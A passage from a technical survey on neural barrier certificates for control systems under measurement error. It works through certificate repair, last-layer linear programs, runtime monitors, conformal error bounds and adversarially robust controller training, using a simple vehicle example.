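The formula is unlikely to allow such large steps for larger networks. If the best available Lipschitz constant for the controller were 34,900 instead of 0.7, the step could be only about 0.000009. Bound propagation can give a much better value of v by bounding the violation directly at the new target. But the shift still enlarges the certified set in every direction, including those where measurement error does no harm. Retraining can change B only where necessary, so it is the better choice if the certified set is already close to an unsafe state.

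The search for counterexamples can skip errors up to ε, because the old certificate B has already passed verification for those. If only one coordinate has an error, raising the bound from 0.25 to 0.30 leaves a sixth of the error range to search. With independent errors in six coordinates, the same increase leaves about two thirds of the error box. After retraining, the verifier has to cover all errors again because B has changed.

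Every repair requires at least one full verification, so raising the bound in very small steps is slow. The hardest certificate in Vertovec and colleagues' experiments took 36 minutes to verify. If every verification took that long, nine repairs would require more than five hours of verification, not counting any time spent measuring the tolerance between repairs.

Margins in the training loss can reduce the number of repairs. With a margin of 0.035 on the step condition, training at a target of 0.30 gives c = 0.49 instead of 0.42. Step 2 then shows that this certificate already tolerates 0.35. But at a target of 0.70, the same margin would need c = 1.05, so the program has to lower the margin as it approaches the limit.

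Junnarkar and colleagues save more time by leaving most of the proof until after training. They begin with a quadratic certificate and initialize the neural certificate to equal it. During training, a gradient search looks for violations. After a set number of consecutive training epochs with no violations among the samples, the program simulates runs from a larger box of states and enlarges the region accordingly, up to a maximum factor. Training ends when the region stops growing, and α,β-CROWN then searches by bisection for the largest part of the region that it can certify.

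A loop over ε could do the same by checking intermediate targets only with gradient searches. This would save time if most targets were valid. But if the final check failed, the program would have no proof for the intermediate certificates either, and would have to go back through them.

Retraining also has to balance new counterexamples against old samples. In one series of docking runs, Wang and colleagues gave counterexamples 100, 500 or 1,000 times the weight of the original samples. The certified tolerance barely changed, at 0.013 or 0.014, but the share of successful runs under adversarial displacements of 0.05 fell from 45% at a weight of 100 to 35% at 500 and 23% at 1,000. They suspect that training overfitted to the counterexamples. Overfitting could be particularly harmful in a loop that raises ε, because each new target lies just beyond the certified range.

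### What a failed repair proves

For a fixed certificate, a confirmed counterexample at one error bound rules out that bound and all larger ones. A failed repair is less conclusive, because training can fail at a target bound of 0.5 and still succeed at 0.6, even though a certificate for 0.6 also covers 0.5. The lowest failed target is therefore only a provisional upper limit.

The choice of λ can cause such a failure. Suppose the program uses λ = 0.9 for the vehicle instead of 0.5. From x = 0, where B = −c, an error of size ε moves the vehicle to a distance of 0.7ε. The step condition then requires 0.7ε − c ≤ −0.9c, or c ≥ 7ε. Since c must be below 1, no certificate of the form |x| − c exists for ε above 1/7, or about 0.143. The loop would stop at a fifth of the true limit, although the controller is just as safe as before. It makes sense to try other values of λ, and perhaps a larger certificate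 network, before reducing s.

The starting weights can also be the problem. Retraining usually begins close to the old certificate, which saves time if only small changes are needed. But a good certificate for a larger bound may have a different shape that gradient descent can't easily reach from there. One full training run from random weights at the failed target tests this.

The training loss does not reliably show whether a target is impossible. At ε = 0.72, the worst error gives a penalty of 0.504 − 0.5c for c below 1.008, and the unsafe position x = 1 gives a penalty of c − 1 for c above 1. No value of c makes both penalties zero, but at c = 1 their sum is only 0.004. An engineer who saw the loss settle at that value might reasonably conclude that a little more training would help.

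An unsafe run is much stronger evidence, because it rules out every certificate for that error bound. For ε = 0.72, a constant error of −0.72 takes the vehicle from 0.2 to an unsafe position at the seventh step. The other failed targets in the table are easier to rule out, since constant errors of −1.00, −0.80 and −0.75 make the vehicle unsafe at the second, third and fifth steps. A program that searched for unsafe runs before each repair could have avoided all four failed attempts.

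The search for unsafe runs can also give an upper bound on ε*. A constant error of −0.715 takes the vehicle past 1 metre at the tenth step. Since 0.70 is certified, ε* must lie between 0.70 and 0.715. If a repair fails and the search finds no unsafe run, the engineers know only that ε* is at least the last certified bound.

### Switching certificates during operation

The loop produces a series of certificates for increasing error bounds. Keeping all of them is useful because a certificate for a smaller error bound usually gives a tighter limit on the system's state. The vehicle's first certificate limits it to 0.35 metres from the middle, and its last to 0.98 metres.

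Suppose that B₁ is a certificate for ε₁ and B₂ is one for a larger bound ε₂. Every error has been at most ε₁ until step T, when a larger error occurs that is still at most ε₂. B₁ no longer gives a guarantee for the next state. However, it does guarantee that B₁(x_T) ≤ 0, because the state x_T depends only on earlier errors. B₂ can take over if B₂(x_T) ≤ 0 as well. Since nobody knows the true state x_T exactly, this has to hold for every state that B₁ allows:

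B₂(x) ≤ 0 whenever B₁(x) ≤ 0

The old certified set must lie inside the new one. If it does, the induction continues with B₂ from step T, and the system stays safe as long as no error exceeds ε₂.

The vehicle's certificates meet this condition because every position within 0.35 metres of the middle is also within 0.42 metres, and so on up to 0.98. Suppose errors of −0.25 have brought the vehicle close to 0.35, and the error then grows to −0.30. The vehicle moves to about 0.385, then 0.403 and 0.411, and approaches 0.42 without passing it.

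If the controller stays the same and the run began in the initial set used for B₂, B₂ covers the whole run, because it allows small errors as well as large ones. The guarantee holds even if nobody notices the larger error. The switching condition matters when a different controller takes over with the new certificate, when engineers know only that the system is somewhere in the old certified set, or when the initial set used for B₂ excludes the run's starting point.

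A new controller may also take over late. If the old one keeps running after the error has grown, the vehicle can move from 0.35 metres to 0.385 metres in one step or 0.403 metres in two. The new certified set must include these positions too.

To train for the switching condition, engineers can treat the old certified set as the initial set for B₂. The loss then penalises positive values of B₂ at sampled states where B₁ ≤ 0. The verifier needs one more query, which searches for a state with B₁(x) ≤ 0 and B₂(x) > 0. This is usually easier than checking the step condition because it involves neither the plant nor the measurement error. Repairing a certificate by subtracting a positive constant meets the switching condition automatically, because lowering B can only enlarge the certified set.

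However, under this condition, a loose early certificate restricts all later ones. If the first certificate for the vehicle had c = 0.9 instead of 0.35, every later one would need c ≥ 0.9, even at ε = 0.30, where 0.42 would otherwise be enough. In other systems, the old certified set may include states from which larger errors lead to an accident. Then no suitable B₂ exists, although the system might still be safe from the original initial set.

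Switching back after the error shrinks, for instance because someone cleaned the lens, requires a different argument. The vehicle may be 0.40 metres from the middle, outside the set for c = 0.35. If errors are at most 0.25 again, the step condition at least halves any positive value of B₁ at each step. In the worst case, the vehicle moves to 0.375, 0.3625 and 0.35625, approaching 0.35 without reaching it. A slightly looser certificate with c = 0.36 would apply again after three steps.

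Engineers could train one network that takes ε as an additional input instead of storing separate certificates. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) similarly trains a network to generate a certificate for each choice of initial and unsafe sets, using examples from FOSSIL, a synthesis tool that formally checks its certificates. For the vehicle, B(x, ε) = |x| − max(0.2, 1.4ε) gives a valid certificate for every ε below 5/7. B never rises as ε grows, so the certified sets are nested. The drawback for a larger system is that the verifier has to cover a range of ε as well as all states and errors.

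### Comparison with a bound fixed in advance

Suppose engineers fix the vehicle's error bound at 0.5 and obtain a certificate with c = 0.70. If they later learn that the sensor can be wrong by 0.6, this certificate gives no guarantee, although the same controller has a certificate for 0.6 with c = 0.84. If they choose 0.8 to be cautious, they get no certificate. In the run above, the program also failed at 0.8, but it still had the certificate for 0.60 and then found one for 0.70.

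A certificate trained for one fixed bound often tolerates larger errors, and measuring its tolerance afterwards costs only a few more checks. Wang and colleagues report both the displacement of the next state that they used in training and the largest one that they could certify afterwards:

| Task | Training | Displacement used in training | Largest certified displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Adversarial | 0.005 | 0.0078 |
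| Pendulum | Neighbourhood | 0.001 | 0.0033 |
| Docking | Adversarial | 0.01 | 0.0131 |
| Docking | Neighbourhood | 0.01 | 0.0156 |

The certified tolerance exceeds the training value by 31% to 230%. Some of this gain comes from a more lenient final check. Training required the certificate to fall by at least 0.005 per step for the pendulum and 0.01 for docking, but the final check required only 0.000001.

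The pendulum result with neighbourhood training also shows that a failed training run is weak evidence that no suitable controller and certificate exist. Wang and colleagues used a neighbourhood of 0.001, the largest at which they found training would converge, yet the resulting controller and certificate tolerated displacements of 0.0033. Suitable pairs therefore existed well beyond the size at which this form of training stopped converging, at least under the more lenient check.

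Finding a good fixed bound by trial and error could take up to four days if the program trains from scratch for each of the eight targets in the vehicle's table, at up to 12 hours per attempt. Repairing the previous certificate should make successful attempts faster, because the program starts from weights that nearly meet the conditions. Failed attempts may not be any faster, since an impossible repair can also run until the time limit.

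The outer loop is less useful if the sensor's error bound is already known, because engineers can train at that bound directly and stop when the certificate passes. Raising ε in steps may still help if direct training fails, because each step gives the optimiser an easier problem. However, it may also lead training towards a certificate shape that works only for small errors.

A fair comparison has to use the same controller, because ε* differs between controllers, and the same verifier, certificate network and time limit. It should also measure the largest error bound that each final certificate tolerates. Otherwise, the loop's measured advantage would include an improvement that the same step would have given the fixed-bound certificate.

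The computing time should include failed attempts for both methods. One baseline is to train from scratch at every ε the loop tries, which would show how much time repair saves. Another is to train from scratch only at the highest bound the loop reached. Engineers wouldn't know this bound beforehand, but the test would show whether the intermediate steps helped training succeed. The size of the certified set also matters, since a method can tolerate more error by allowing the system to come closer to unsafe states.

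Junnarkar and colleagues certify regions up to 78 times larger than those from a baseline method based on linear matrix inequalities. The improvement may come from the neural certificate, the more precise verifier or the adversarial training rather than from growing the region in steps. To isolate the effect of the steps, they would have to compare this approach with training directly on the final region.

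Each method also needs several training runs, each starting from different random weights. In Wang and colleagues' five runs of neighbourhood training on the pendulum, the standard deviation of the certified tolerance was about a third of the mean. With that much spread, comparing one run of each method could easily put the worse method ahead.

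## Repairing the last layer, retraining on violations, changing the controller

The loop over ε repairs a certificate by retraining all its weights. Of two other repair methods, one was developed for obstacles that appear after deployment and the other for plants with unknown equations. Both can be adapted to measurement error, with some losses. Above ε*, no repair of the certificate helps, and the controller has to change.

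### Solving for the last layer

Lv and colleagues consider a system that meets a new obstacle after deployment, such as a mining vehicle on its usual route. The obstacle adds unsafe states. The old certificate may not be positive in these states, and the old controller may steer into them. The repair keeps the old certificate and controller in most of the state space and replaces them only in a box around the obstacle. In the main experiments, the box extends past the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width on each side, so an obstacle from 2 to 3 metres gets a box from 0 to 5 metres.

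The last layer of a neural certificate only computes a weighted sum:

B(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the state x, and w is the list of weights in the last layer. The repair keeps φ and looks for a new w. Since φ comes from a certificate for another region, the method first stretches and shifts the box to match that region. In the formulas below, φ includes this step.

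With φ, π and λ fixed, the three conditions are linear in w. The program imposes them on a grid of states in the box:

- w · φ(x) ≤ −δ₁ where the system can enter the box
- w · φ(x) ≥ β + δ₂ inside the obstacle, for a chosen β > 0
- w · (φ(f(x, π(x))) − λφ(x)) ≤ −δ₃ at every grid point

The margins δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ account for the states between grid points. Suppose that every state is within η of a grid point, that φ has Lipschitz constant L_φ, and that the absolute values of the weights in w add up to at most W. Then w · φ changes by at most W · L_φ · η between a state and the nearest grid point, and δ₁ and δ₂ both equal this bound. The margin δ₃ is W · L_φ · (K + λ) · η, where K is a Lipschitz constant of the whole step from one state to the next.

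A linear program can solve these inequalities by giving each one a shortfall, the amount by which w may miss it, and minimising the total. If the total is zero, w · φ meets the conditions everywhere in the box, so no separate verifier is needed. If the total is positive, no last layer within the limit W satisfies all the inequalities on this grid with this controller.

In that case, a second stage adjusts the controller's weights, using the total shortfall as the loss, and solves the linear program again after each change. If this takes too long, a third stage trains a new controller and certificate from scratch, but only for the box.

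### Crossing between the old and new certificates

A run can enter and leave the box, and at each crossing the step condition compares values of two different functions. Let B′ be the new certificate, with its own constant λ′. Multiplying B′ by a positive number α keeps it valid, so α can bring the two functions to a common scale. Lv and colleagues require two inequalities:

- on entry, α · (highest B′ just after) ≤ λ · (lowest B just before)
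- on exit, (highest B just after) ≤ αλ′ · (lowest B′ just before)

Suppose λ and λ′ are both 0.5. If B can be as low as −0.6 just before entry and B′ is at most −0.2 just after, α must be at least 1.5. If B′ can be as low as −0.5 just before exit and B is at most −0.5 just after, α can be at most 2. Any α from 1.5 to 2 therefore works.

These inequalities are stricter than safety requires, because the induction holds if B′ ≤ 0 after every entry and B ≤ 0 after every exit.

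A reachability tool finds the states where runs cross the edge of the box. If it computes only a limited number of steps, it could miss later crossings. A cautious alternative is to include every state in the old certified set from which the next step enters the box.

### Results with new obstacles

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four benchmarks: the test systems B1 and B2, a car that has to climb out of a valley, and a pendulum. All 20 repairs succeeded. These are the times in seconds:

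| System | Global retraining, first obstacle | Local retraining, first obstacle | Staged repair, first obstacle | Staged repair, later obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 222 | 68 | 14–15 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 197 | 50 | 11–54 |
| Mountain car | 1,114 | 173 | 322 | 28–29 |
| Pendulum | failed | 637 | 932 | 83–86 |

Global retraining builds a new controller and certificate for the whole state space from scratch. It failed within two hours on the pendulum's first obstacle and on every later obstacle in all four systems. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 therefore covers only three cases, in which staged repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times as fast. The comparison did not include continuing to train the old global weights, which might have been a stronger baseline.

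Much of the gain on the first obstacle comes from working in a small box, where even training from scratch was six to seven times as fast as in the whole state space. On the mountain car and the pendulum, the first two stages failed on the first obstacle, so going straight to local retraining would have saved time.

Reusing φ helped more with later obstacles. In 15 of the 20 repairs, the linear program alone was enough, and it was 17 to 50 times as fast as local retraining, not counting the time for the check at the edge of the box. φ had to come from a similar problem, though. On the mountain car and the pendulum, the linear program failed for every obstacle when it used φ from the original certificate, but succeeded for the later obstacles when it used φ from a certificate that local retraining had built for an earlier obstacle.

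Box size matters too. In tests on the third obstacle, boxes at 0.6 times the standard size were too small on all four systems, and at 1.4 times, repairing the last layer alone was no longer enough on any of them.

After five obstacles, the repaired systems earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original controllers. Between the first and third obstacles, the reward fell by 4.4% on B1, 0.4% on B2, 1.8% on the mountain car and 13% on the pendulum.

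Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield, a kind of safety filter. Over 200 runs of B2 with three obstacles, repair took 115 seconds in total and the shield took 159. At that rate, repair saves time overall only after about 145 runs, so a shield is probably the better choice for an obstacle that soon disappears.

### Using the linear program for a larger measurement error

The same linear program should work for a larger error bound. This is an inference from the form of the conditions, not a published result. Choose sample errors e₁, e₂ and so on, each of size at most ε, and require at every grid state x and for every sample eⱼ

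w · (φ(f(x, π(x + eⱼ))) − λφ(x)) ≤ −δ

The error changes the coefficients of w, but the inequality is still linear in w. The value of λ has to be fixed beforehand, because otherwise the condition would contain the product of λ and w. If every allowed error is within η_e of a sample, δ has to grow by W · L_φ · L_f · L_π · η_e to cover the errors between samples. With m sample errors, the program has m times as many step inequalities.

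For the vehicle, let φ(x) consist of |x| and the constant 1, so that B(x) = w₁|x| + w₂. The certificate with c = 0.35 has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.35. Now raise the error bound to 0.30, with λ = 0.5. For positive w₁, the largest value of B at the next position 0.5x − 0.7e occurs at one of the two extreme errors, so −0.30 and 0.30 are the only samples needed. The worse of them gives

w₁(0.5|x| + 0.21) + w₂ ≤ 0.5(w₁|x| + w₂)

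which simplifies to 0.21w₁ + 0.5w₂ ≤ 0. With w₁ = 1, w₂ can be at most −0.42. The linear program therefore finds the certificate with c = 0.42 directly, without the counterexamples and retraining that the loop needed.

Keeping φ fixed can also make repair impossible. Suppose the earlier layers compute only the constant 1 and a number that is 0 up to 0.35 metres from the middle, rises to 1 at 0.40 metres, and stays at 1 beyond that. With λ = 1, this number is a valid certificate for errors up to 0.25. But every weighted sum of the two outputs has the same value at all positions from 0.40 metres outwards, including the unsafe ones. A constant error of −0.30 takes the vehicle from 0.2 metres to beyond 0.40 metres in four steps, so no choice of w gives a certificate. The controller could tolerate this error, and retraining the earlier layers could produce a valid B.

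The case for local repair is also weaker, because a larger error bound changes the step condition everywhere, whereas a new obstacle leaves distant states unaffected. At ε = 0.30, the vehicle's old certificate misses the condition by 0.035 at every safe position, so the linear program would need a grid over the whole state space instead of a small box. Local repair is more promising if the error grows only in some places, for example where low sun blinds a camera on one stretch of road.

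With a separate controller inside the box, the system chooses between the two controllers using the measured state, so within ε of the edge it may choose the wrong one. Both certificates must allow for this. The combined controller can also jump at the edge, in which case it has no Lipschitz constant and the margin above no longer covers the errors there. Repairing only the last layer avoids both problems because it leaves the controller unchanged.

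### Retraining on recorded violations

The linear program needs the plant's equations. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) assume that the equations are unknown but that engineers can run the system and observe its states. Their method works in continuous time and collects its training data with a monitor, a program that checks each run against the certificate.

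The monitor checks the state every 0.1 seconds and flags it if it is unsafe or if B is positive. It also estimates B's rate of change by dividing the difference between successive values by the time between them. Inside the certified set, this rate may be at most −B, so the monitor flags any state where the estimate is higher. A second version of the monitor estimates how soon the system could become unsafe or break a certificate condition, given a limit on the system's acceleration, and can warn in advance.

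The flagged states become training data for the usual three-term loss, whose third term uses only states where B ≤ 0. Training then continues, updating either the certificate alone or both the certificate and the controller. As printed, the algorithm doesn't use flagged states where B is positive unless they are initial or unsafe.

In one test, a delivery drone flew among 1,024 others. Before repair, it stayed out of the unsafe set 93.99% of the time. After 1,000 monitored runs and retraining, this rose to 99.13%. Each run lasted about two minutes, so the average unsafe time fell from about 7 seconds per run to about 1. Retraining with a simpler monitor that flagged only unsafe states raised the figure to 96.61%, even though that monitor collected more unsafe states (878) than the one that used the certificate (548). The certificate probably helps because it can reveal a problem before the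 drone gets too close to another.

In the other test, a ship had to avoid 32 others. Its controller was already safe nearly 100% of the time, so Yu and colleagues repaired only the certificate, which left the ship's safety rate unchanged. After a first round with 15,000 monitored runs and a second with 20,000 more, they found significantly fewer violations of the certificate conditions.

None of this proves safety, because the monitor checks only the states that the runs visit, and without the plant's equations one cannot prove what happens in between. The estimated rate of change of B is also inexact. Even after repair, the drone's certificate broke the condition on this rate about 9% of the time, so it was not a valid barrier certificate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a repaired controller could be worse than the original, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method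 for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

If the plant's equations are known, the flagged states can be added as samples to the learner-verifier loop, and the verifier can then supply the proof. But to repair a certificate for larger measurement errors, the monitor needs the true state. Suppose the vehicle's sensor has a constant error of −0.30 metres and the certificate has c = 0.35. The true position approaches 0.42 metres, outside the certified set, but the sensor reading approaches 0.12 metres. A monitor that used the same sensor would flag nothing. Engineers would have to record the runs with a more accurate sensor, for instance on a test track.

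### Changing the controller

With the controller u = −0.7y, the vehicle has no certificate for errors of up to 0.8, because ε* is 5/7. Replace 0.7 with an adjustable gain k, so that u = −ky. The next position is then

(1.2 − k)x − ke

For gains above 0.2 and up to 1.2, the worst error is a constant −ε, which pushes the vehicle towards kε/(k − 0.2). This stays below 1 as long as ε is below 1 − 0.2/k, so

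ε* = 1 − 0.2/k

A gain of 0.7 gives an ε* of 5/7, or about 0.714, and a gain of 1.2 gives 5/6, or about 0.833. Above 1.2, the controller overcorrects and ε* falls again, to about 0.47 at a gain of 1.5.

With a gain of 1.2, the next position is −1.2e, whatever the current position. Errors of up to 0.8 therefore leave the vehicle at most 0.96 metres from the middle, and B(x) = |x| − 0.96 meets the step condition with λ = 0. With λ = 0.5, the condition would fail at x = 0, because B must be at most −0.48 one step later but can be 0.

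The condition holds with λ = 0, so the vehicle moves from every safe position into the new certified set in one step. The new controller can therefore take over anywhere in the safe region.

No controller can tolerate a larger error than this one, even if it also uses earlier readings. Suitable errors can give vehicles at every starting position from −0.2 to 0.2 the same reading. The vehicles then receive the same command, so the stretch of positions they cover grows by a fifth in one step. This can continue until the stretch is longer than 2ε. After that, errors can still give the same reading to all vehicles within a stretch of length 2ε, which grows to 2.4ε in the next step. If ε is 5/6 or more, this length is at least 2 metres, and at least one vehicle is unsafe.

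When errors are small and random, the higher gain makes the vehicle stray further from the middle. With independent errors of standard deviation 0.05, its typical distance rises from about 0.04 to 0.06 metres. The controller also steers harder in response to the same reading. Engineers might therefore prefer to keep the gain at 0.7 until larger errors make the change necessary.

For a larger network, a method based on Lv and colleagues' second stage could search for a better controller by solving the linear program with sampled errors and changing the controller's weights to reduce the total shortfall. For the vehicle at ε = 0.8, any gain above 1 and below about 1.22 allows a certificate.

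### Training on perturbed observations

A more common approach is to train the controller with false readings from the start. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error to earn reward, an adversary can shift each reading by up to ε during training. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, measured how much performance this costs on four simulated robots. The table gives each controller's total reward with true readings and under the most damaging of six attacks:

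| Robot | Ordinary training, true readings | Ordinary training, worst attack | Strongest adversary, true readings | Strongest adversary, worst attack | BARPO, true readings | BARPO, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
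| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary reduced the reward with true readings by between about a third and nearly three quarters. Li and colleagues argue that such training gets stuck on controllers that are robust but perform poorly. Their method, BARPO, mixes ordinary training with training against an adversary that picks whichever reading most changes the controller's behaviour, instead of the one that most lowers the reward. It lost at most about 7% of the reward with true readings and did better under attack on all four robots. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the training method, not from robustness itself.

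Other methods add a penalty to the training loss instead of training on perturbed runs. The weight of this penalty sets the balance between ordinary performance and robustness. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) adjusts the weight automatically during training. Compared with the fixed-weight penalty it builds on, one version of this method raised the worst reward under attack on Hopper from 859 to 1,487, but lowered the reward with true readings from 3,487 to 2,617. On Walker2d, it raised both.

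Some of these penalties discourage the controller's commands from changing when the reading changes, which can be the wrong goal for an unstable plant. Lowering the vehicle's gain from 0.7 to 0.5 makes its commands less sensitive to error, but ε* falls from 0.71 to 0.6 because the controller no longer corrects the vehicle's position strongly enough.

Testing with attacks also can't replace a certificate. Andam and colleagues tested each method against 2,328 trained attackers on each robot, far more than earlier studies used, but a stronger attacker may exist. They also reported the controllers that had done best under attack, so the figures may be optimistic. A high reward doesn't prove that a robot avoided every unsafe state. After robust training, engineers still have to find a certificate for the new controller and verify it at the error bound they need.

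## Estimating the error and watching it in operation

A certificate for an error bound ε proves safety only while the error stays within ε. Before deployment, engineers can support this assumption by measuring errors and estimating a bound from them. During operation, a monitor can warn them that the proof may no longer apply. Some methods don't use a bound, but they need another assumption instead.

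### Learning about errors from labelled data

Measuring the error requires a second source for the true state, such as a motion-capture system or a much more accurate sensor. Readings paired with true states are called labelled data. The largest error in this data is not by itself a bound, because later errors may be larger.

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, modelled the sensor instead of bounding its error. They combined an idealised model of what the sensor should detect with a noise model trained on data. For an image-based version of the mountain car, a generative network reproduced blur and changes in contrast. The laser scanner on a one-tenth-scale racing car was harder to model. Metal surfaces can deflect its rays, creating apparent gaps in the wall that arise too abruptly for a continuous network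 to reproduce. They trained a classifier to predict which rays go missing, and set the readings for those rays to the scanner's maximum range.

A verifier then checked the sensor model, the controller and the car together. Earlier controllers for this car had passed verification in simulation but crashed in reality, and covering the reflective surfaces greatly reduced the number of crashes. The new proofs account for such reflections, but they hold only for noise that the trained model can produce. Waite and colleagues noted that their evaluation could also yield a statistical bound on the estimation error, but left its use in verification to later work.

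### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a bound that the next error will respect with a chosen probability. It needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Let α be the acceptable probability of exceeding the bound. Sort the sizes of N past errors from smallest to largest, and take the k-th one as the bound, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and α = 0.1, the bound is the 90th smallest.

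The method requires the new error to be exchangeable with the old ones, which means every ordering of the N + 1 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to N + 1, so it is at most the k-th smallest old error with probability at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

A small α needs a lot of data. For α = 0.001, engineers need at least 999 errors, and with exactly 999 the bound is the largest of them. With fewer, k exceeds N and the method gives no finite bound. The probability is also an average over possible data sets, so the bound computed from a particular data set may be too low. With 999 independent errors, there is about a 13.5% chance (0.998⁹⁹⁹) that later errors will exceed the bound more than twice as often as intended.

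### From one reading to a whole run

Suppose the measurement error exceeds ε with probability 0.001 at each step, and a run has 200 steps. The union bound adds the probabilities for the separate steps, so the probability that at least one error exceeds ε is at most 200 · 0.001 = 0.2. If the errors are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.18. A certificate that would prove safety for unlimited time if the error never exceeded ε now proves that a 200-step run is safe with probability at least 80%. At 1,000 steps, the union bound reaches 1 and no longer gives any guarantee.

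The probability of an accident may be far lower, though the certificate doesn't prove this. With c = 0.35, a single error has to reach about 1.18 metres to carry the vehicle from the edge of its certified set to an unsafe position in one step.

Keeping the total probability at 5% over 200 steps requires a probability of 0.00025 per step, and therefore at least 3,999 calibration errors. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) warns that such bounds become too conservative to be practical as runs get longer. Errors within a run are also usually not exchangeable, because consecutive readings share the same lighting and surroundings.

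A better approach is to treat each run as one data point and record only its largest error. With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest of these maxima, and the error in a new run stays within it at every step with probability at least 95%. With an ε-robust certificate for that bound, the vehicle then stays in the certified set for the whole run, also with probability at least 95%. Only the runs have to be exchangeable, so errors within a run may depend on each other, and may even drift if they drifted in the same way in the calibration runs.

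The calibration runs also depend on the controller, because it determines which states the system visits. Engineers therefore have to calibrate again after changing the controller. Repairing only the certificate doesn't change the system's behaviour, so the bound remains valid.

The error can also depend on the state. For instance, camera images may blur at high speed, and laser rays may reflect only at certain angles. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore calibrated bounds that vary with the state. On the mountain car, these gave tighter safety guarantees than bounds that vary with time.

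Geng and colleagues extended the method to regions in several dimensions and used a genetic algorithm to choose the regions. Each region can have its own confidence level, while the level for the whole run stays fixed. On the mountain car and a small racing car with a laser scanner, their reachable sets were significantly smaller than those from time-based bounds. They used reachability analysis over a fixed number of steps, but their regional bounds could also serve as ε(x) in a certificate's step condition.

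A bound that holds with certainty would avoid these probabilities. A project listed on CPS-VO, a cyber-physical systems research website, aims to provide such a bound for perception networks. It plans to use monotone networks, for which these bounds can be proved, and supervisors that override a network's output when necessary.

### When conditions change after calibration

The conformal guarantee no longer holds if conditions change, because the new errors are not exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose the vehicle's errors are normally distributed and exceed 0.25 metres with probability 0.001 in clear weather. If fog doubles their typical size, this probability rises to 0.1. The chance that ten independent readings all stay within the bound then falls from 99% to 35%.

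Certifying the system for a larger error bound than the calibration data require is one protection. A bound of 0.5 would bring the probability in fog back down to 0.001, but the certificate would then need c = 0.70 instead of 0.35. The added protection is a good reason to raise ε as far as the controller allows, even if the sensor is currently accurate.

Adaptive conformal methods instead adjust the bound as new errors come in, but they need true states during operation to measure those errors. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, also point out that monitors built on these methods give only average or long-run guarantees, which don't limit false alarms when someone watches a run continuously.

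### Verifying the certificate just ahead of the system

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* describes a monitor for certificates that are too large to verify in full. The monitor observes the state at regular intervals and checks the certificate conditions only where the system might go next. It needs the plant's equations and the limits on the control input, but not access to the controller.

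At each observation, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen horizon, whatever the controller does. If the region contains an unsafe state, the monitor searches between that state and the current one for a point where B = 0. It then checks the certificate on the linear piece of the ReLU network around that point, and on neighbouring pieces within the region. If a check fails, the monitor can hand control to a backup controller.

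As long as there is no warning, the certificate conditions hold along the run for at least the next h seconds, where h might be the time a vehicle needs to stop. This guarantee requires each check to finish before the next observation and to cover h plus two observation intervals. The two extra intervals are needed because the result can arrive one interval late and must stay valid for another interval, until the next result arrives.

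The test case was one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new command every 100 milliseconds. Each check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even with a horizon of 200 steps. The monitor gave no warnings in 323 runs with either of two small certificates that full verification had proved valid. It found violations in a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons, for which full verification had timed out after two hours.

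The paper gives no false-alarm rate. A warning means the certificate fails somewhere in the region, but the satellite might never go there. For an invalid 16-layer certificate, the number of runs with a warning rose from 5 at a horizon of 40 steps to 181 at 200 steps, as the region grew. The timing results are averages, but the guarantee requires every check to finish on time. Near the edge of the certified set, the monitor may have to check many more pieces.

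### Testing whether the certificate's value rises

Cao and colleagues monitor certificates for random systems, where the certificate B is never negative, is at least 1 on unsafe states, and doesn't rise on average. Their monitor observes the value of B at each state and tests whether B rises on average, without needing a model of the plant.

The test works like a series of bets against the certificate. The monitor starts with a score M = 1. Before each step, it chooses a stake s ≥ 0 using only earlier observations. After the step, it multiplies M by

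1 + s · (B at the new state − B at the old state)

The stake is at most 1/B at the old state, which keeps M from becoming negative. If the certificate is valid, M cannot rise on average, however the stakes are chosen. By Ville's inequality, M then reaches 1/α with probability at most α. For α = 0.05, raising an alarm at M = 20 therefore produces a false alarm in at most 5% of runs. This guarantee is "anytime-valid", meaning that it holds even though the monitor checks the score at every step. The monitor's adaptive strategy sets a larger stake when B has recently been rising and a stake of zero when B has been falling.

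The monitor has no matching guarantee of detecting an invalid certificate in time. If B rises at every step, the limit on the stake prevents M from growing by a larger factor than B. If B starts at 0.1, M can reach 20 and trigger the alarm only when B reaches 2, but the system may already be unsafe at B = 1. If B starts at 0.02, the alarm can come at B = 0.4.

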